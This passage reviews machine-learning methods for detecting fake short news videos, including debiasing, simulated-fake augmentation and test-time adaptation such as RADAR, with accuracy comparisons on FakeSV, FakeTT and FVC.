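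The penalty also doesn't rule out memorisation. An encoder could learn the usual label of each training event and output only that label. The discriminator couldn't identify the event from the label, but the encoder's output would be useless for a new event. Memorisation is easier with few events, and FakeTT has only 286. With few events, the discriminator also penalises few kinds of event-specific detail. If no training event involves an earthquake, the penalty won't train the encoder to ignore pictures of collapsed buildings.

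FANVM, by Hyewon Choi and Youngjoong Ko (2021), applied the idea to video. It estimates the topics of a video's title and comments, uses the difference between them as a sign that viewers dispute the title, and trains against a topic discriminator. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* attributes FANVM's weak transfer to the limited range of events in its training data.

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues on FakeSV, FANVM's accuracy fell 5.5 points, from 79.7% on the split by date to 74.2% on the split by event, although it is trained to ignore topics and so should lose little when the test contains only new stories. SV-FEND, which has no such training, dropped by 2.7 points and TikTec by 0.7. In the transfer tests between corpora, FANVM had the lowest average of the five detectors, at 52.6%.

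*MOMENTA* (Abdollahinejad, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) still uses gradient reversal, applying it to posts with text and images, but its discriminator is trained to recognise the corpus instead of the event. *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* points out that the most important signals differ between topics, and that fusion can amplify a bias towards one topic. Removing topic information from the features may therefore also remove information about which signal the detector should rely on.

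### Subtracting the biased part of a prediction

Debiasing methods reduce a detector's reliance on shortcuts in the signals themselves. For example, a detector may have learned that the word "real" tends to accompany real videos, and so count the comment "It's real, not special effects, it's on CCTV" as evidence that a video is real. Counterfactual inference estimates what the detector would have predicted from the biased signal alone and subtracts that from its full prediction. If the whole post scores 1.8 for "real" and the comments alone score 1.5, only 0.3 comes from the other evidence.

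*Mitigating World Biases* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMVD, the first detector to apply such reasoning to several biases in fake news videos. It sorts the biases into static, dynamic and social, based on how short videos mislead people. In independent tests, *Enhancing Fake News Video Detection via LLM-Driven Creative Process Simulation* (Bu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measured 75.8% for MMVD on FakeSV, compared with 80.9% for SV-FEND. On FakeTT, MMVD reached 67.5%, barely more than answering "real" every time would score. However, these tests removed the social inputs from every detector, so MMVD had no data for its handling of social bias.

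TGFC-SVFN, by Zong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Fine-grained Counterfactual Inference for Short Video Fake News Detection*, uses a different kind of subtraction. ChatGPT-3.5 writes a short analysis of each post, and a text model learns from this together with the post's own text. The text model then guides the training of a picture model and a sound model. At each stage, the detector makes one prediction from the features $x_0$ and another from a copy with random noise $\epsilon$ mixed in:

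$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat p=p(x_0)-p(x_t).$$

The value of $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. Part of the training loss is the cross-entropy of $\hat p$, the clean prediction minus the noisy one. Suppose a video is fake, and the detector gives it a 0.9 probability of being fake from the clean features and 0.6 from the noisy ones. The difference of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, while the clean prediction alone would have a loss of 0.11. The network can lower the loss by relying on details that the noise destroys. After training, the detector outputs just the clean prediction, which worked best of the four variants that Zong and colleagues tried.

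This approach treats whatever survives the noise as bias, which is a strong assumption. A real sign of falsehood may survive and be treated as bias, while a memorised detail of a training event may disappear and be treated as useful evidence.

The results suggest that the method does not solve the problem of new events. On FakeSV split by date, TGFC-SVFN reached 92.0%, compared with 79.7% for a classifier that used only the title and transcript. On the split by event, it reached 81.7% against 80.6%, so the whole system added about one point. Zong and colleagues tested the system's separate parts only on the date split, where removing the counterfactual step lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The benefit of that step could come largely from stories that recur.

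The 92.0% accuracy may also be too high. It corresponds to 471 correct answers out of 512 videos, while the scores of SV-FEND and FANVM in the same comparison are consistent with the usual test set of 542 videos. The test ran in batches of 64, so it may have skipped an incomplete last batch of 30 videos. If the detector had got all 30 wrong, its accuracy would be 86.9%.

Evidence from written news suggests that debiasing doesn't protect detectors against shortcuts in general. Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite real and false texts in a formal or informal tone, so that each tone went with one label in training and the other in the test. Averaged over 16 corpora, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 9%, and the accuracy of three detectors designed to resist bias fell from 77–78% to 9–15%. The link between tone and label was exaggerated, but a debiasing method should handle this kind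 of link.

### Adding simulated fakes to the training data

A more varied corpus could make detectors less reliant on shortcuts by breaking the link between specific footage and labels. Bu and colleagues point out that a single clip can serve many false stories, but a corpus contains only those that someone posted and a fact-checker refuted. For instance, simulated footage of a 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash could be passed off as a black-box recording or as footage of a China Eastern Airlines crash.

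Their system, AgentAug, creates the missing combinations. It cuts the training videos into clips, and a vision-language model describes each clip and rates its quality, newsworthiness and impact. Language models then help to produce fakes in four ways:

- They invent a news event to go with a clip.
- They take a news text and add clips whose descriptions match it.
- They change facts in a video's text but keep it compatible with the pictures.
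- They keep the text and replace the weakest clips with more striking ones from other videos.

This gave 3,278 new fakes based on FakeSV and 2,592 based on FakeTT. To choose which to use, AgentAug finds the 30% of validation videos on which the detector's prediction is least certain, retrieves the simulated fakes most similar to them, and briefly trains the detector on those fakes. It selects the fakes if the detector then does better on the uncertain videos. AgentAug repeats this on five divisions of the data and keeps the fakes it selected at least three times.

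Bu and colleagues tested only on videos that people made, so the results show whether the gains hold on real fakes. The table gives accuracy in percent on splits by date. SVRPM is another detector from 2024.

| Detector | FakeSV, original data | With random fakes | With selected fakes | FakeTT, original data | With random fakes | With selected fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVD | 75.8 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
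| FANVM | 78.4 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| SV-FEND | 80.9 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| SVRPM | 81.3 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 82.9 |

Adding selected fakes improved every detector, by 1.1 to 3.7 points. The smallest gains on FakeTT amount to about three videos, but improvements in all eight cases are unlikely to be chance. Adding random fakes lowered accuracy in five of the eight cases, possibly because adding only fakes changes the mix of labels. FakeTT's older videos already contain a larger share of fakes than its newest ones, so extra fakes make the training data less like the test data.

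Some simulated fakes may also be mislabeled. A true report that a program has illustrated with archive clips would not count as fake under FakeSV's definition. Even so, this kind of simulated fake helped SV-FEND most. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy on FakeSV from 83.8% to 79.3%, below its score with no simulated fakes.

AgentAug, like FakeVV, uses language models to write text only for the fake class, so a detector may learn to recognise the models' style. Wang and colleagues guard against this in Official-NV by including machine-written text in the real class too. A test on existing human-made videos would not reveal the problem, which would appear later, when honest uploaders used AI to write their captions.

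Safety training can limit the supply of simulated fakes. When Wan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite texts in the voice of a particular age group or gender, it often refused because the text contained misinformation. AgentAug leaves out fully generated video, which Bu and colleagues considered too hard to control in 2025. Luo and colleagues generated copies of FakeSV videos, which took about five minutes of computing for each five-second clip. At that rate, 3,278 such clips would take about 11 days. They keep each original and its copy on the same side of the split, because otherwise a detector could be trained on a story that is also in the test set.

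None of these tests measures transfer to a new corpus. The gains on the split by date show that simulated fakes add useful variety, but these fakes come from the same platforms and follow the same labelling rules as the test videos.

### Learning from hidden words in new videos

T3SVFND, by Zhang and colleagues, adapts to new videos by predicting hidden words, which requires no labels. It hides 15% of the words in a video's title and on-screen text, then predicts them once from the remaining words and the sound, and once from the remaining words and the frames. If a video shows a flooded street and the text reads "Heavy [hidden] floods the city centre", the frames should help it predict "rain".

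The training has two stages:

1. On labelled videos, the network learns both tasks together by minimising $L_{\text{label}}+\alpha L_{\text{words}}$, where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the hidden words.
2. On unlabelled test videos, it minimises only $L_{\text{words}}$. This changes the cross-attention layers that join text with sound and pictures, as well as the layers that guess the words. The classifier stays fixed.

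The adjusted network then classifies the videos. Learning how words, sound and pictures go together in the new videos is meant to give the classifier better features as well.

On FakeSV, T3SVFND reached 80.9% accuracy when the data were split by event and 84.5% when split by date, compared with 78.5% and 81.2% for SV-FEND. In the event split, nearly all the improvement from the hidden-word task came from adapting to the test videos. Accuracy was 77.5% without the task and 77.6% when the model guessed hidden words only during ordinary training.

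Training a network to guess missing words does not directly teach it to tell truth from falsehood, since it can fill the gaps in a hoax as easily as in a true report. But this training never uses the network's own verdicts, so a wrong verdict cannot become a training label.

The test is easier than real use in two ways. The published algorithm alternates steps on labelled and test videos until training converges, so the test videos seem to be available during the original training, whereas a platform would have to adapt to videos that arrive later. Zhang and colleagues also tried different values of $\alpha$ and of the share of hidden words on one of the five test groups, which may make the results look slightly better.

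*Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) combines adaptation at test time with features meant to hold across domains. The method handles news that pairs genuine images with false text, but not video.

### RADAR: learning from confident verdicts

RADAR, the detector in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, does train on its own verdicts. It starts from a network that has learned from one corpus and adapts it to unlabelled videos from another, without access to the original training videos. The method depends on the finding that confident verdicts on an unfamiliar corpus are more often right than doubtful ones. For each batch of new videos, it works as follows:

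1. **Measure doubt.** RADAR calculates the entropy of each verdict, the measure that MAGIC3's router uses on FakeSV. It is 0.33 for a verdict of 90% fake and 0.69, almost the maximum, for one of 55%.
2. **Find references.** A memory holds the videos from the last six batches. For each video, RADAR retrieves between 4 and 12 with similar frames, text and speech, then drops those whose entropy is above a threshold. The thresholds range from 0.24 to 0.6, so a reference needs a verdict of at least 94% or 71%, depending on the setting.
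3. **Align the features.** RADAR averages the references' embeddings, with more weight for confident ones, and pulls the new video's embeddings towards this average. Because confident videos tend to resemble the original training data, this should move the new video into territory that the classifier knows.
4. **Assign a provisional label.** This pseudo-label depends half on the network's own verdict and half on those of the references, with more weight for similar ones.
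5. **Train and classify.** RADAR trains on the pseudo-labels, the alignment and a term that lowers entropy. It changes only the last layer of each encoder and the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. It then gives the final verdicts for the batch.

Suppose the network gives a video a 45% probability of being fake, and its references average 90%. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 67.5%, so the pseudo-label is "fake", although the network alone would have labeled the video "real".

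A network was trained on one of three datasets (FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC) and adapted to another, which gives six pairs. Videos arrived either in random batches of 128 or event by event, in batches of six to nine. The last four columns of the table show the event-by-event results, and all figures are accuracy in percent. Tent, an earlier method from image recognition, adapts only the normalisation layers and only by lowering the entropy of its predictions. READ, another general method, changes the weight of each signal according to how reliable it seems.

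| Trained on, tested on | Always "fake" | RADAR, random batches | No adaptation | Tent | READ | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeTT, FakeSV | 49.9 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 52.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| FVC, FakeSV | 49.9 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| FakeSV, FakeTT | 58.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| FVC, FakeTT | 58.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 64.6 |
| FakeSV, FVC | 59.1 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
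| FakeTT, FVC | 59.1 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 60.8 |

RADAR scored 63% to 68% in random batches and 61% to 66% event by event. It was the most accurate method on every pair in both tests, and event by event it averaged 3.6 points more than the same network without adaptation. But it still misjudged more than a third of the videos, and when trained on FakeTT and tested on FVC, it was only 1.7 points more accurate than labeling every video fake.

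On some dataset pairs, RADAR improves macro-F1 more than accuracy. After training on FakeSV, the unadapted network had a macro-F1 of 40.3 on FakeTT because it labelled nearly every video fake. RADAR raised this to 61.4, while accuracy rose by only three points.

In the event-by-event test, the first batch about an event contains six to nine videos, which can serve as references for one another. This makes the test less realistic, because on a platform, the first video about an event has no such references.

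A detector that searches for evidence may need less adaptation. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (2026) introduces SIEVE, which was trained on FakeTT and scored 73.2% on FakeVV without any adjustment. Guessing would give 50%. The result isn't directly comparable with RADAR's, because a search can often check the single changed name in a FakeVV title.

### When confident errors reinforce themselves

Tent's failure shows the main danger of training a detector on its own predictions. With random batches, it averaged 62.1% over the six pairs, slightly better than the 60.6% without adaptation. With videos processed event by event, it averaged 56.9%, close to the 56.0% from labeling every video "fake". Its macro-F1 fell to between 38 and 43, so it was giving almost every video the same label.

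The cause lies in what lowering entropy does to a verdict. Let $p$ be the probability of "fake" and $s$ the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is positive when the verdict is "fake" and negative when it is "real". The slope of the entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p\,(1-p).$$

Training lowers $H$ by moving $s$ further from zero without changing its sign, so a verdict of 70% fake moves towards 80% whether or not the video is fake. In a random batch, the real and fake verdicts change the shared layers in different directions, but in a batch about one event, most verdicts may be the same. The network is then already biased towards that label when it starts on the next event.

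SAR, a method designed to make such adaptation more stable, collapsed in the same test. After training on FakeSV, it scored 41.2% on FVC, almost exactly that dataset's share of real videos.

RADAR's references are meant to prevent this, and the ablation in *Nip Rumors in the Bud* supports the design. A detector trained on FakeTT and adapted to FVC reached 50.0% accuracy when the pseudo-labels were based only on its own predictions, compared with 56.6% without adaptation. Accuracy was 63.4% with the references, but 58.0% when they included uncertain videos. The tests used random batches, where reinforcement should be weaker than in a stream of single events.

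References help less if they share an error, which is likely because they often come from the same event. Suppose seven videos tell a true story in an unfamiliar style. The network is 90% sure that three are fake and gives the other four a 45% chance of being fake. By the rule above, all four get the pseudo-label "fake", and training makes the network more confident in its mistake. If the three confident predictions had been correct, the same rule would have corrected the other four.

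The rule therefore tends to push an event towards a single label. This suits FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC, where most events have only one label, and may explain part of RADAR's gain. It could reduce accuracy on events with both real and fake videos, such as a true report among many fakes. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* examined pseudo-labels separately on ten lopsided events and found them more accurate than the network's own labels, but it did not examine them separately on balanced events.

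Errors can also outlast the event that caused them, because the memory drops a video after six batches but the changes to the network remain. The tests ran through each corpus once, covering at most 3,624 videos, so they do not show whether accuracy would hold over months of use.

A forger could exploit this by first uploading genuine videos that resemble the fake in footage and wording and that the detector confidently labels real. If the detector then gives the fake a 70% probability but its references average 5%, the combined figure is 37.5%, and RADAR trains on the fake as a real video. Neither *Nip Rumors in the Bud* nor the paper on T3SVFND tests its method on a manipulated stream. The rewriting attacks by Wan and colleagues targeted text detectors that do not adapt during use.

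Such a test would need little new material. Researchers could insert re-uploads of real videos before selected fakes in the event-by-event stream, then measure how many re-uploads it takes to change a verdict and whether accuracy drops on later, unrelated events. Running an unadapted copy of the detector on the same stream would show how much of the error comes from adaptation.
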